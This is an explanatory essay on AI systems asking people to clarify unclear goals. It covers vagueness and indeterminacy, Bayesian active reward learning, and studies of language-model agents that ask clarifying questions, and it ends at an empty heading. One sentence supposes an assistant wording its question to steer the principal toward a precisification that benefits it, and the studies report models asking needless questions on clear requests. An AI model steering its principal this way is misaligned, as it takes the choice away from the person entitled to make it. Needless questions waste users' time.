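# AI systems that ask people to settle what an unclear goal means

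## What does it mean for a goal to be unclear, and what can an agent do about it?

People give AI systems goals in ordinary language, such as "tidy these files", "book a cheap flight" or "make this essay read better". The words cover most cases, but sometimes a case arises that they don't cover, or that they cover in two different ways, and the system has to act on an unclear instruction. It can stop and ask the person who gave the instruction. This is often the right remedy, but whether it works depends on how the goal is unclear.

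OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to ask when a request is unclear. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." OpenAI wants the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants its Claude models to behave, tells them to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and to ask in cases of genuine ambiguity. The model has to do a good deal of interpretation before it asks anything. For example, someone who wants "a word that means happy" may well like several to choose from, and someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content rewritten.

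Anthropic calls those whose instructions the model gives weight to "principals", and distinguishes them from third parties, whose interests matter but who don't give it instructions. A principal, then, is the person or body an AI system acts for and whose answers it defers to. A clarification query is a question the system asks a principal about what its goal requires.

Much of the theory of machine goals expresses goals as reward functions instead of words. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each outcome or course of action, and the machine aims for high numbers. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) describe value alignment as the problem of making the values in a reward function match those of the people who have a stake in the system. An English instruction can leave some outcomes unaddressed, but a reward function gives every outcome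 a number, so whoever translates the instruction into a reward function fills in the gaps, on purpose or by accident.

### Ambiguity, uncertainty and indeterminacy

Suppose a donor gives an AI assistant money to spend on "reducing animal suffering". The donor may have meant something definite that the words didn't convey, such as helping farm animals or helping pets. This is ambiguity, where the speaker meant one of several things and the listener cannot tell which from the words. The donor can resolve it by saying in a sentence which one they meant.

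In other cases, the goal's meaning is clear but the agent lacks a fact. For example, the assistant may not know whether a new type of perch leaves hens with fewer broken bones. This is uncertainty, because the goal has a definite requirement in this case and the agent does not know what it is. The assistant should probably ask a vet rather than the donor.

A goal can also be indeterminate, which means that nothing in the facts, or in the meaning and use of its words, settles what it requires. Indeterminacy is easy to confuse with uncertainty, since both feel like not knowing what to do. *Indeterminate Oughts*, by J. Robert G. Williams, distinguishes the two with a pair of cases. You may have promised to vote for Mary as party president, and you have since learned that Fred's policies are much better. In the first case, which Williams takes from Michael Smith and Frank Jackson, you cannot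 remember whether you made the promise at a social gathering some time ago, but a guest with a better memory could tell you. In the second, you remember every word, but the words were ambiguous, and you were neither clearly too drunk to bind yourself nor clearly sober enough. The guest cannot help, because you already have all the facts and they do not settle whether you made a promise. Williams remarks that wondering and gathering evidence seem out of place once you know that there is no fact to find.

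Promises also matter here because they are indeterminate wherever their words are. A commitment not to work at the weekend is unclear wherever "work" or "weekend" is unclear, and a contract to install a water pipe safely is unclear wherever "safely" is. The same presumably goes for instructions to an AI system. Even if its designers gave it a perfectly exact rule, such as "do what the principal asked", the rule would make an indeterminate demand whenever a principal used an inexact word.

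Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) draws similar distinctions by giving the word "nice" invented meanings for numbers. If the only rules are that numbers above 15 are nice and numbers below 13 are not, then nothing in the meaning settles whether 13, 14 and 15 are nice, and arithmetic can't settle it either. Fine calls this deficiency of meaning vagueness. If "nice" instead has two separate definitions, "above 15" and "above 14", like two entries in a dictionary, it has too much meaning and is ambiguous, since 15 is nice under the second definition but not the first. If "nice" just means "above 15", we can still ask whether there are infinitely many nice twin primes (primes that differ by two). Fine allowed that this might be undecidable, but the sentence lacks no meaning, so any difficulty is in knowing whether it is true.

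### Words that meet a new case

It is often unclear whether a word applies in borderline cases, such as a color between red and orange or a man whose hair is thinning. It can also be unclear in cases nobody anticipated. In 1945, Friedrich Waismann called this open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, say that a predicate has open texture if there could be an object for which nothing in the established use of the word or in the non-linguistic facts determines whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, and a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. People who used the word "cat" before such a creature appeared had no reason to decide whether it would be a strange cat or a new species.

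A less fanciful example, which Shapiro and Roberts take from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy, is the word "mother". Speakers could once assume that the woman who produced the ovum also carried the foetus. Technology has made it possible for these to be different women, and Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask which is the real mother, because the word never had a use that covered the new circumstances. Shapiro and Roberts attribute this to a failed presupposition. The word's use relied on the two roles going together, so its meaning is unsettled when they don't.

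Waismann held that speakers can remove ordinary vagueness with a rule, for example by agreeing that a man is tall from 1.835 metres upwards. He thought they could not remove open texture in advance, because they do not know where the next doubt will come from. If he is right, a principal who writes longer and more careful instructions will leave fewer cases unclear but cannot eliminate them all.

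Hanoch Ben-Yami criticizes the idea of open texture, arguing that Waismann fails to separate points about meaning from points about knowledge and is wrong to see open texture as the possibility of vagueness. Another objection is more relevant to goals. Many philosophers, after Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, think that a word like "gold" picks out a real kind in nature, and that science discovers the kind's boundaries. If "suffering" is such a word, then a hard case about suffering is a case of uncertainty after all, and science will settle it. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they point out that people classify for many purposes (tomatoes go with lettuce in a recipe and with oranges in biology), and that it is unclear what makes science the authority on a given word's meaning, or whose intentions decide this. A donor who talks about animal suffering probably leaves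 some questions about its meaning to science, but not necessarily all of them.

### Making an unclear word exact

Fine offered a way to reason with unclear words without treating them as exact. A precisification is one admissible way of making an unclear expression exact. An admissible one must leave the clear cases alone, so a man with no hair still counts as bald. It must also respect what Fine calls penumbral connections, which are logical ties among the unclear cases. If Herbert, whose hair is thinning, counts as bald, then so must a man with fewer hairs. If a blob on the border of pink and red counts as red, it cannot also count as pink.

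Under supervaluationism, the theory Fine defended, a claim is true if it is true on every admissible precisification (every acceptable way of making its vague terms precise), false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. If a blob is on the border between pink and red, "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indeterminate. But "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no precisification makes it both, and "the blob is pink or red" is true, because every precisification makes it one or the other. Fine used this to argue against giving unclear sentences a third value, "indefinite", and working out the value of a compound sentence from the values of its parts. "The blob is pink and pink" is indefinite and "the blob is pink and red" is false, even though each joins two indefinite claims, so the value of the whole must depend on more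 than the values of the parts.

Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson deny that there are gaps of this kind. They hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary but that people cannot find out where it lies, so indeterminacy is a kind of uncertainty that nobody can remove. Dobbe and colleagues see the same disagreement underlying debates about AI safety, where some approaches assume that all values can be ranked, others that the relations between values are fuzzy, and others that values cannot be compared at all. Dobbe and colleagues themselves prefer Ruth Chang's notion of parity, on which two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good.

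### The hens and the shrimp

Suppose researchers work out the entire biology of shrimp, including every nerve pathway and reaction to injury. The donor formed the idea of animal suffering from dogs, hens and people, long before anyone knew these things. Nothing in the donor's words, past remarks or habits of speech settles whether a shrimp's states count as suffering. "Animal suffering" could be made precise narrowly, to exclude those states, or broadly, to include them. The assistant can fund a project for hens or one for shrimp.

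| Project | Value on the narrow precisification | Value on the broad precisification |
|---|---|---|
| Hens | 10 | 10 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 100 |

Asking the donor to clarify carries a penalty of 1 in the same units. Using only two precisifications is a simplification, since a real word has a great many. Fine thought speakers grasp them all together, much as someone can understand what a precise shade of red is without being able to specify one.

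Each column is in effect a reward function, so the donor's unclear goal amounts to two reward functions, with no reason to favor either. "The hen project reduces animal suffering" is true because it holds on both precisifications, while "The shrimp project is the better one" is indeterminate because it holds only on the broad one.

The table also uses a common scale, on which a point in one column is worth the same as a point in the other. This scale is illustrative and contestable. Dividing both figures in the broad column by a hundred keeps shrimp ahead of hens by the same ratio on the broad precisification, but any method that adds across the columns may then favour the hens project instead.

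Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, makes a similar assumption in a similar puzzle. Alpha, who cares only about Alpha, is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet, and someone called Omega will come out. A small investment now will make Omega rich. In one version, Alpha has an even chance of coming through unscathed, and otherwise Omega is somebody else. In the other, the machine changes Alpha so that it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Williams uses the same payoffs for both versions, while granting that one might value survival less after such radical changes. In the first version, Alpha can weight the payoffs by their probabilities and add them up, and the sum favours investing. In the indeterminate version, as in the donor's table, there are no probabilities to weight the payoffs by.

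### Guess, average, pick or ask

The assistant might guess, acting on the precise interpretation that seems most likely to be what the donor's goal requires. This is sensible when the goal is ambiguous, and Anthropic's advice about the most plausible interpretation is advice on how to guess well. But in the shrimp case, there is no correct answer for the assistant to guess.

The agent might instead give each precisification a weight, as though the weights were probabilities, and fund the project with the higher weighted average value. This treats indeterminacy as uncertainty, so it suits an epistemicist. Even for an epistemicist, Williams points out, whether to average depends on what kind of truth is unknown. If the unknown boundary is an ordinary matter of fact, averaging over it is standard practice. If it is a truth about what has value, Williams thinks an agent should leave that uncertainty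 out of the calculation. He leans towards treating the boundary as an ordinary matter of fact but knows of no compelling argument either way. Averaging also depends heavily on the common scale.

The assistant might instead pick a precisification and act on it, knowing that nothing makes it the right one. Williams examines two rules for doing so. Caprice permits any act that is best on at least one precisification. Under Randomize, the agent chooses at random, giving each act a probability equal to the share of precisifications that favour it. In *Indeterminate Oughts* he defends a more demanding version, mind-making, in which the agent resolves to treat all such cases the same way from then on. A neutral critic cannot fault the result, because calling it wrong would mean taking a side on a question that nothing settles.

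Such a choice is still uncomfortable, because the process that led to it could as easily have led to the opposite one, and Williams expects a moral agent to avoid such choices where it can. If you have promised a bower bird something blue, and you have a blue spoon and a greenish-bluish fork, the spoon is the better choice because it is clearly blue. The hen project seems similarly safe if the donor just wanted some project that reduces animal suffering, since it does so on both precisifications. If the donor wanted the project that reduces suffering most, the hen project is the right choice on one precisification and a distant second on the other.

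Finally, the assistant can ask. If a fact were missing, this would be active learning, in which a system chooses which questions to have answered. But the donor has no more facts about shrimp than the assistant has. The donor has authority over the gift and over the words that came with it. Fine observed that a linguistic decision can close a gap left by deficient meaning, by extending the meaning of the word without changing what it already covers. Shapiro and Roberts describe how linguistic communities do this when a new case turns up. They may rule the case in or out, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms. A donor can do the same on a small scale. Asking should let the assistant act on a precisification chosen by its principal rather than by the assistant or by chance. But that choice may not be independent, since the assistant decides whether to ask, when, and in what words.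 An agent that stood to gain from one precisification could word the question so as to get it.

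## How does a machine choose which question to put to a person?

Most of the mathematics for choosing questions comes from robotics. For example, a robot shows someone two ways of carrying a coffee cup across a table, the person picks one, and the robot uses that choice to work out what the person cares about. Researchers call this active reward learning, and they want it to take as few questions as possible because every question takes someone's time. They treat the unclear goal as uncertainty about which reward function the person has.

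### What an answer does

The robot begins with a list of features, numbers that describe a movement, such as how close the cup comes to a laptop or how far it tilts. A candidate reward function gives each feature a weight, and the reward for a movement is the weighted sum of its features. Someone who worries about spills puts a large weight on tilt. To learn the reward function, the robot only has to learn the weights. Before it asks anything, it assigns a probability to each candidate set of weights, and these probabilities are its prior.

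The robot also needs a model of how people answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use the standard one, the noisy-choice model. It assumes that people usually pick the option with the higher reward but sometimes slip, and that they slip more often when the options are close:

$$P(q = \xi_k \mid Q, w) = \frac{e^{R_w(\xi_k)}}{\sum_{\xi \in Q} e^{R_w(\xi)}}$$

Here $Q$ is the question (the set of options offered), $q$ is the person's answer, $w$ is a candidate set of weights, and $R_w(\xi)$ is the reward that $w$ gives option $\xi$. If two options have the same reward, the model predicts that the person is equally likely to pick either. If one is ahead by 1 point, it predicts that the person picks that option 73% of the time, and if it is ahead by 3 points, 95% of the time. Many versions multiply the rewards by a constant, β, which sets how reliably the person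 picks the option with the higher reward.

When the answer comes, the robot updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$P(w \mid Q, q) \propto P(q \mid Q, w)\,P(w)$$

The robot multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that someone with those weights would have given this answer, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Because the model allows for mistaken answers, a single answer never rules a candidate out. The robot then picks another question and repeats the process. Finding the best sequence of questions is generally intractable, so these systems choose the question that scores best at each step, without planning ahead.

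### Three ways to score a question

Volume removal favors the question that should strip the most probability from the candidates. If $P(q \mid Q)$ is the chance of an answer, averaged over all the candidates, the score is

$$\text{volume removal}(Q) = 1 - \sum_q P(q \mid Q)^2$$

This is highest when the robot expects every answer equally often.

Information gain is the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about the weights. Uncertainty here means entropy, written $H$, and one bit of it is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Bıyık and colleagues use the fact that the same quantity can take two forms:

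$$\text{information gain}(Q) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_q[H(w \mid Q, q)] = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w[H(q \mid Q, w)]$$

In the second form, the first term measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will answer, and the second term measures how unsure the person would be when answering. A question scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

Value of information is about what the agent will do with the answer. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, define it for systems that recommend products, and the same definition works for any choice of action $a$:

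$$\text{value of information}(Q) = \sum_q P(q \mid Q)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[R_w(a) \mid q] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[R_w(a)]$$

For each possible answer, the agent finds the best action it could then take and estimates that action's value. It averages these values and subtracts the value of the best action it could take without asking. The difference is the question's value of information. If asking has no drawbacks, this can't be negative, because the agent could always ignore the answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues prove this for agents that choose from a fixed set of actions in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). They also show that information gain is a special case of value of information, in which the agent is rewarded only for being certain.

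### An informative question that changes nothing

Suppose a household robot can bring its owner either tea or instant coffee. A jug of milk is on the table, so the owner can add milk without help. The robot has four candidate reward functions, all equally likely.

| What the owner likes | Value of tea | Value of coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee with milk | 0 | 8 |
| Tea with milk | 10 | 0 |
| Black tea | 10 | 0 |
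| Tea with lemon | 10 | 0 |

If the robot asks nothing, it should bring tea, which is worth 7.5 on average. "Do you take milk?" splits the candidates two and two, so a truthful answer gives one bit of information. But if the owner says yes, tea is worth 5 on average and coffee 4, and if the owner says no, tea is worth 10. The robot brings tea either way, so the value of information is zero. "Would you rather have coffee?" splits the candidates one against three and gives only 0.81 bits. A yes gets the owner a coffee worth 8 and a no gets a tea worth 10, for an average of 9.5, which is 2 more than without asking. The milk question also scores higher on volume removal, by 0.5 to 0.375.

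Vendrov and colleagues criticize information gain because often only a little of the information affects what to recommend. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues make the same criticism for robots in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. Many different weights lead to the same behavior, so a robot that tries to pin down every weight wastes questions on differences that don't affect what it does. They score a question by how similar they expect the remaining candidate reward functions to be after the answer, in whatever respect the designer cares about, such as how they rank a set of movements. In one simulated test, a robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the researchers then applied the learned reward function to a different make of arm. Across their tests, their method beat information gain by up to 85% at learning reward functions that carry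 over to a new setting. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes another rule, under which the robot looks for two plausible reward functions where mistaking one for the other would lead to bad results, and shows the person the best movement under each.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that choosing questions by value of information instead of information gain mostly reduced the number of questions and hardly improved the answers. They tested two versions of a language-model assistant that answers ambiguous factual questions, with another language model playing the user. With a small model, the version that used value of information reached its best score, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. The version that used information gain asked up to 9 and stayed below 0.54. With larger models, the two versions were again close on correctness, and the information-gain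 version again asked more questions.

Information gain remains popular in robotics partly because it is easier to compute than value of information, which requires finding the best action after every possible answer. For a robot arm, that means solving a new planning problem each time. A robot that will use what it learns for many tasks also has no single decision by which to judge a question's value. Information gain does much better than asking at random. In a simulation in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a robot needed about 958 random questions to reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10%, compared with 563 chosen by information gain and 413 chosen for being near the boundary where the preference flips.

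### The donor's question at even odds

For now, we assume that the donor meant either the narrow sense of "animal suffering" or the broad one, and that the assistant doesn't know which and considers the two equally likely.

The hen project is then worth 10 and the shrimp project, at 0 or 100, is worth 50 on average, so an assistant that acts at once should fund shrimp. If it asks first and the donor answers truthfully, it will fund hens for 10 half the time and shrimp for 100 the other half. That averages 55, so the value of information is 5. Asking reduces this average by 1, to 54, which is still more than 50, so the assistant should ask. All of the gain comes from the narrow case, where the assistant funds hens, worth 10, instead of shrimp, worth nothing.

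If the assistant thinks there is only a 10% chance that the donor meant the broad sense, both projects are worth 10 on average, and asking raises this to 19. The value of information rises from 5 to 9, even though the information gain falls from one bit to 0.47. An answer is worth most when the two projects are equally valuable on average, as they are here. If the assistant were instead 95% sure of the broad sense, an answer would be worth only 0.5, too little to justify asking.

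### Overnight flights and indistinguishable speeds

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) starts from a mistake designers make. Alice is setting up an assistant to buy her flights, at toy prices. She likes cheap flights, but would pay 5 dollars to avoid a layover and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. She first tells the assistant to consider only price, and it picks a 6-dollar flight over the 7-dollar nonstop she would prefer. She adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks the nonstop, and she thinks she has finished. But she has forgotten to penalize overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly picked one while she was watching. The next time she needs a flight, it buys a cheap overnight one she doesn't want.

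An earlier method, Inverse Reward Design, treats Alice's reward function only as evidence of what she wants among the flights she was looking at. The assistant therefore stays unsure about overnight flights, which is an improvement, but it has no way to find out whether she minds them. Mindermann and colleagues let the assistant ask by offering Alice a short list of reward functions, chosen by information gain, from which she picks the one whose results she likes best. One such list in effect makes her choose between a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime one. She would rather have the nonstop than either, but choosing the daytime flight shows that she will pay extra to avoid flying overnight.

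Mindermann and colleagues tested this method with a simulated designer, not with people, on a flight task with 20 features per flight and on a navigation task in a small grid. After 20 questions, they measured how much the agent lost in new environments by not knowing the true reward function. Well-chosen lists did better than random lists and the earlier method, and the agent often recovered the true reward function exactly. The researchers said they would like to try the method on people.

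Bıyık and colleagues tested their method on people, starting from the observation that a robot can rate a question highly even when a person can't give a useful answer. Suppose a robot wants to know how fast to reach for a plate, and knows only that the right speed is between 0 and 10 meters per second. Under volume removal, a popular rule at the time, it tries to cut that range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, a difference nobody can see. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a question whose options are identical. The person can only guess at random, so each answer has a probability of one half and the score is 1 − (¼ + ¼) = ½, the maximum for a question with two options. The information gain is zero, because the person is just as unsure of the answer as the robot. They suggest that volume removal had worked in practice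 because the search for the highest-scoring question usually got stuck on one that scored well but not highest.

In simulations of four tasks, robots that used information gain learned faster. The researchers then recruited 15 people for two of the simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 for a reaching task with a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half from each rule, without knowing which was which. Participants found the information-gain questions easier to answer in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they also preferred the behavior the robot learned from those questions.

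Later systems choose more than which options to compare. In *INQUIRE*, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues use information gain to choose the type of question, so the robot can ask for a demonstration, a comparison, a correction or a yes-or-no answer. In most of their simulated tasks, the robot asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. When they set a penalty of 20 for a demonstration and 5 for a yes-or-no question, it asked more yes-or-no questions. *CRED* (2026) varies the surroundings in which the person sees the options. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends information gain to reward functions that are neural networks.

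### Features that the demonstrations left open

Scoring rules all work from the probabilities the robot already has, and those may be wrong. Many robots get them from demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the task. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine someone showing a robot how to carry coffee. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything, and passes a nearby laptop at varying distances. A robot using standard methods would infer that the laptop doesn't matter. That may be true, or the person may have had too much else to think about.

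Merker and colleagues call their method Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying. It gives each feature its own β in the noisy-choice model:

$$P(\xi \mid w, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i(\xi)$ is the value of feature $i$ in demonstration $\xi$, $w_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product $w_i\beta_i$. If it is close to zero, the person may not have cared about the feature or may not have paid attention to it, and the demonstrations alone can't show which.

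To find the doubtful features, the robot measures how much each one varied between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are paying attention to it. Normal variation differs between features, so Merker and colleagues simulate many robots, some that optimize a given feature and some that ignore it, and record how much the feature varies in each group. The robot compares the person's demonstrations with these records to infer which set of features the person most probably neglected. Beforehand, a language model removes features irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple, because these also vary and asking about them would waste the person's time.

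The robot then tells the person which feature it is unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. When it learns from both sets, it assumes that the person was paying attention to the laptop in the new demonstrations and to the other features in the old ones. If the distance to the laptop still varies a lot in the new demonstrations, the person probably doesn't mind how close the robot gets to it.

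In simulation, a robot arm started with 10 demonstrations and received up to 5 more. It recovered the true reward function faster with this method than when it asked about random features. The robot had less to gain when the neglected feature was the cup's height above the table, because demonstrations that got the other three features right tended to get this one right too.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm in three conditions. The robot asked for more demonstrations without comment, after performing the movement it had learned so far, or after naming the feature it was unsure about. On a scale where the full range of possible movements spans 1, the learned reward function improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, and got worse by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions. These changes were small, and the improvement depended on the robot's assumption about attention.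 When Merker and colleagues removed that assumption, the reward function got worse in the third condition too, by 0.017. When they applied the assumption to all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Naming the feature therefore seems to help largely because the robot can interpret the demonstrations in light of what the person was attending to. People's demonstrations also changed, as they took less care over the features the robot hadn't named.

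Participants did not find it significantly less work when the robot named a feature. Five liked this condition best, five preferred to see the robot's own attempt first, and two preferred no guidance. The robot always named the right feature in this trial, so only the simulations tested whether it could find that feature by itself.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot starts from a prior that keeps what it learned about the well-attended features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and sets the irrelevant ones close to zero. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so information gain picks pairs of movements that differ in them. In simulation, this beat ordinary information gain by 13% after five questions, and by 30.8% in the most favorable case. In a study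 with 12 people, the prior and naming the feature each improved the learned reward function, and naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, against 31.7 for the people who gave demonstrations in the earlier study, though overall workload was not significantly lower.

If naming the feature leads people to attend only to it, they give no information about how to trade it off against the rest. For this reason, in simulations with only one neglected feature, the learned reward function improved at first and then got worse. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the other factors.

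### The true reward function

All of these methods assume that a true reward function exists before the robot asks about it. Mindermann and colleagues say that the designer knows it implicitly. In simulations the assumption holds automatically, because the researchers pick the reward function first and generate the answers from it. It nearly holds in the two studies by Merker and colleagues, because they told participants to care about keeping the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. Bıyık and colleagues let people follow their own preferences, but had them rank the features beforehand so that they would answer consistently. None of these trials tests what happens when the person has not yet formed a view.

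The noisy-choice model assumes that a person's weights are fixed, so if someone answers one way today and the other way tomorrow, it treats the change as error. Bıyık and colleagues let people answer "About Equal", but they model this as a difference in reward too small to notice. The model cannot represent two options as on a par in Ruth Chang's sense, which means that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. It gives each option a single number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

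A robot can also become confident in a reward function when the true one was never on its list. Mindermann and colleagues tested this by giving the simulated designer a reward function that depended on combinations of features, while the learner considered only simple weighted sums. The learner grew more certain but still chose badly in new environments. Bayes' rule always divides all the probability among the listed candidates, even if none of them is right or no right one exists. In the donor's case, the even odds and the "truthful answer" make sense only if the donor already meant either the narrow sense or the broad one. If nothing determines which sense the donor meant, the calculation that made asking worth 5 points no longer applies.

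## How well do language-model agents ask about unclear instructions?

A language-model agent reads the instruction and whatever else it can find, such as files or web pages, and then writes its next step, which can be a question to the user. It doesn't usually keep a list of possible reward functions with a probability for each. Developers can tell the model when to ask, make it ask whenever it reports enough uncertainty, or train it to ask.

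The leading laboratories' published instructions on asking for clarification are brief. OpenAI's rule, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, is "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." It is a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the Model Spec, so context alone can override it. OpenAI lists asking among the safeguards against misaligned goals, which include cases where the assistant misunderstands a task or a third party misleads it. Neither OpenAI's "when appropriate" nor Anthropic's "genuine ambiguity" specifies how unsure a model should be, or how much should be at stake, before it asks.

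More specific prompts don't necessarily help, at least with small models. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, questions about financial tables and scored its answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct answers. The model scored 0.31 when it answered immediately and 0.18 when the prompt made it ask a clarifying question every time. When the prompt left the choice to the model, it scored 0.48, but it asked for clarification more often on clear questions (41%) than on ambiguous ones (33%).

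### A threshold on the agent's own uncertainty

An agent can be unsure what to do even when the request is clear. A shopping agent may struggle to find one particular shirt among hundreds of similar ones, and asking the customer won't make the search easier. If the customer wrote only "find me a shirt", asking for a color and size would help. An agent that reports a single confidence score may give the same low number in both cases.

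*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, June 2026) has the agent report two numbers at every step. Action confidence is the agent's estimate of how likely its next action is to help. Request uncertainty is 0 if the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent reports request uncertainty before it chooses an action, and it must ask for clarification if that number is 0.5 or higher.

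Matsnev tested how well language-model agents ask for clarification on online shopping tasks and on household tasks in a text simulation, after removing details from half of the tasks (for example, "put a mug somewhere"). Five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, attempted 100 tasks of each kind. The main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of clarification requests made on incomplete tasks) with recall (the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asked). On household tasks, the average F1 was 0.39 when the agents reported a single confidence score and 0.68 when they reported two numbers. On shopping tasks, it rose from 0.18 to 0.46.

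These are large improvements from a low base. An agent that asked on every task would have an F1 of about 0.67, because half its questions would be needed and it would never miss an incomplete task. The household average is therefore about as good as always asking, and the shopping average is well below it. The models also differed widely on shopping tasks, where GLM-4.7 asked about 83% of the incomplete requests and GPT-5.1 asked about 11%.

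The right threshold also depends on the model. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks, the share of incomplete requests GPT-5.1 asked about fell from 48% to 4%, while DeepSeek's F1 improved from 0.72 to 0.88. Reporting the extra number may also distract the agent from the task. With it, average task success fell from 28.6% to 27.0% across all tests, and from 54% to 23% for DeepSeek on the household tasks. Matsnev found that agents sometimes reasoned at length about whether the request was complete and hardly at all about what to do next.

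### CIGAsk: a reward for useful questions

Li, Wu and Meng trained their model with reinforcement learning. In their method, CIGAsk (September 2026), the model attempts each task several times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Another language model, GPT-4o, plays the user. It is given what the user meant and told to answer only the question the model asks.

In one of their examples, a simulated user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the question, and the model gave a wrong total of 131,028. The trained model asked which period the user meant, was told the end of 2019, and correctly answered 73,260. Both models asked a question, so a reward for asking would not have distinguished them.

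CIGAsk instead rewards a question according to how much the user's reply helps to predict the right answer:

$$\text{information reward} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h, a, u) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h, a)$$

Here $y^*$ is the right answer, $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the model's question and $u$ is the user's reply. $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the right answer. If that probability is 20% without the reply and 60% with it, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. The reward is zero if the reply leaves the probability unchanged and negative if the reply lowers it. Li, Wu and Meng limit this reward to between −0.5 and 2 and multiply it by 0.3 before adding it to the reward for the final answer.

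CIGAsk's reward is related to the information gain that robots use to choose questions. A robot has to estimate the gain before it hears the reply and without knowing the right answer, whereas CIGAsk calculates its reward after the reply, using the right answer. That is possible only during training, and the hope is that the model learns to ask good questions when the right answer isn't available.

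The information reward can't teach a model to ask if it never asks in the first place. CIGAsk therefore adds a separate reward at the end of each attempt, which depends on whether the people who labeled the dataset had marked the request as ambiguous:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

On 1,952 questions about financial tables, the 7B model trained with CIGAsk scored 0.795. The same model scored 0.581 after ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations, and it never asked a question. The CIGAsk version asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Only about 16% of the dataset is ambiguous, so if the test questions have a similar mix, it asked roughly three needless questions for every two useful ones. CIGAsk led to fewer needless questions with another small model, Gemma-2-9B,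 which asked for clarification on 81% of the ambiguous questions and only 3% of the clear ones.

When trained without the reward for when to ask, the 7B model asked for clarification on only 17% of ambiguous questions. It also failed more often when it did ask, for example by asking a question and then answering it itself. When trained without the information reward, it still asked for clarification on 76% of ambiguous questions, but its score on the questions where it asked fell from 0.77 to 0.70. Li, Wu and Meng trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

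Training also depends on a user who gives sensible replies. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with a 3B model as the simulated user, the score fell to 0.677. Of the eight replies they checked from the 3B model, only one matched the intended meaning. For example, when the trained model asked which period the user meant, the simulated user said "Fiscal Year 2019" instead of "Q1 to Q2". Real people misunderstand questions too, and nobody has yet tested CIGAsk with real people.

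In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward to train a separate model to ask questions on behalf of customer-service agents. They found that if the simulated user reveals everything in response to a vague question, the model learns to ask vague questions, so they used a simulated user that gives details only when the question is specific. Their method raised task success by 3.7% on average across five agents. In one comparison, they rewarded questions that a language-model judge rated highly, and average success fell from 15.4% to 13.2%, below the result with no questions at all.

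### Questions that users can answer

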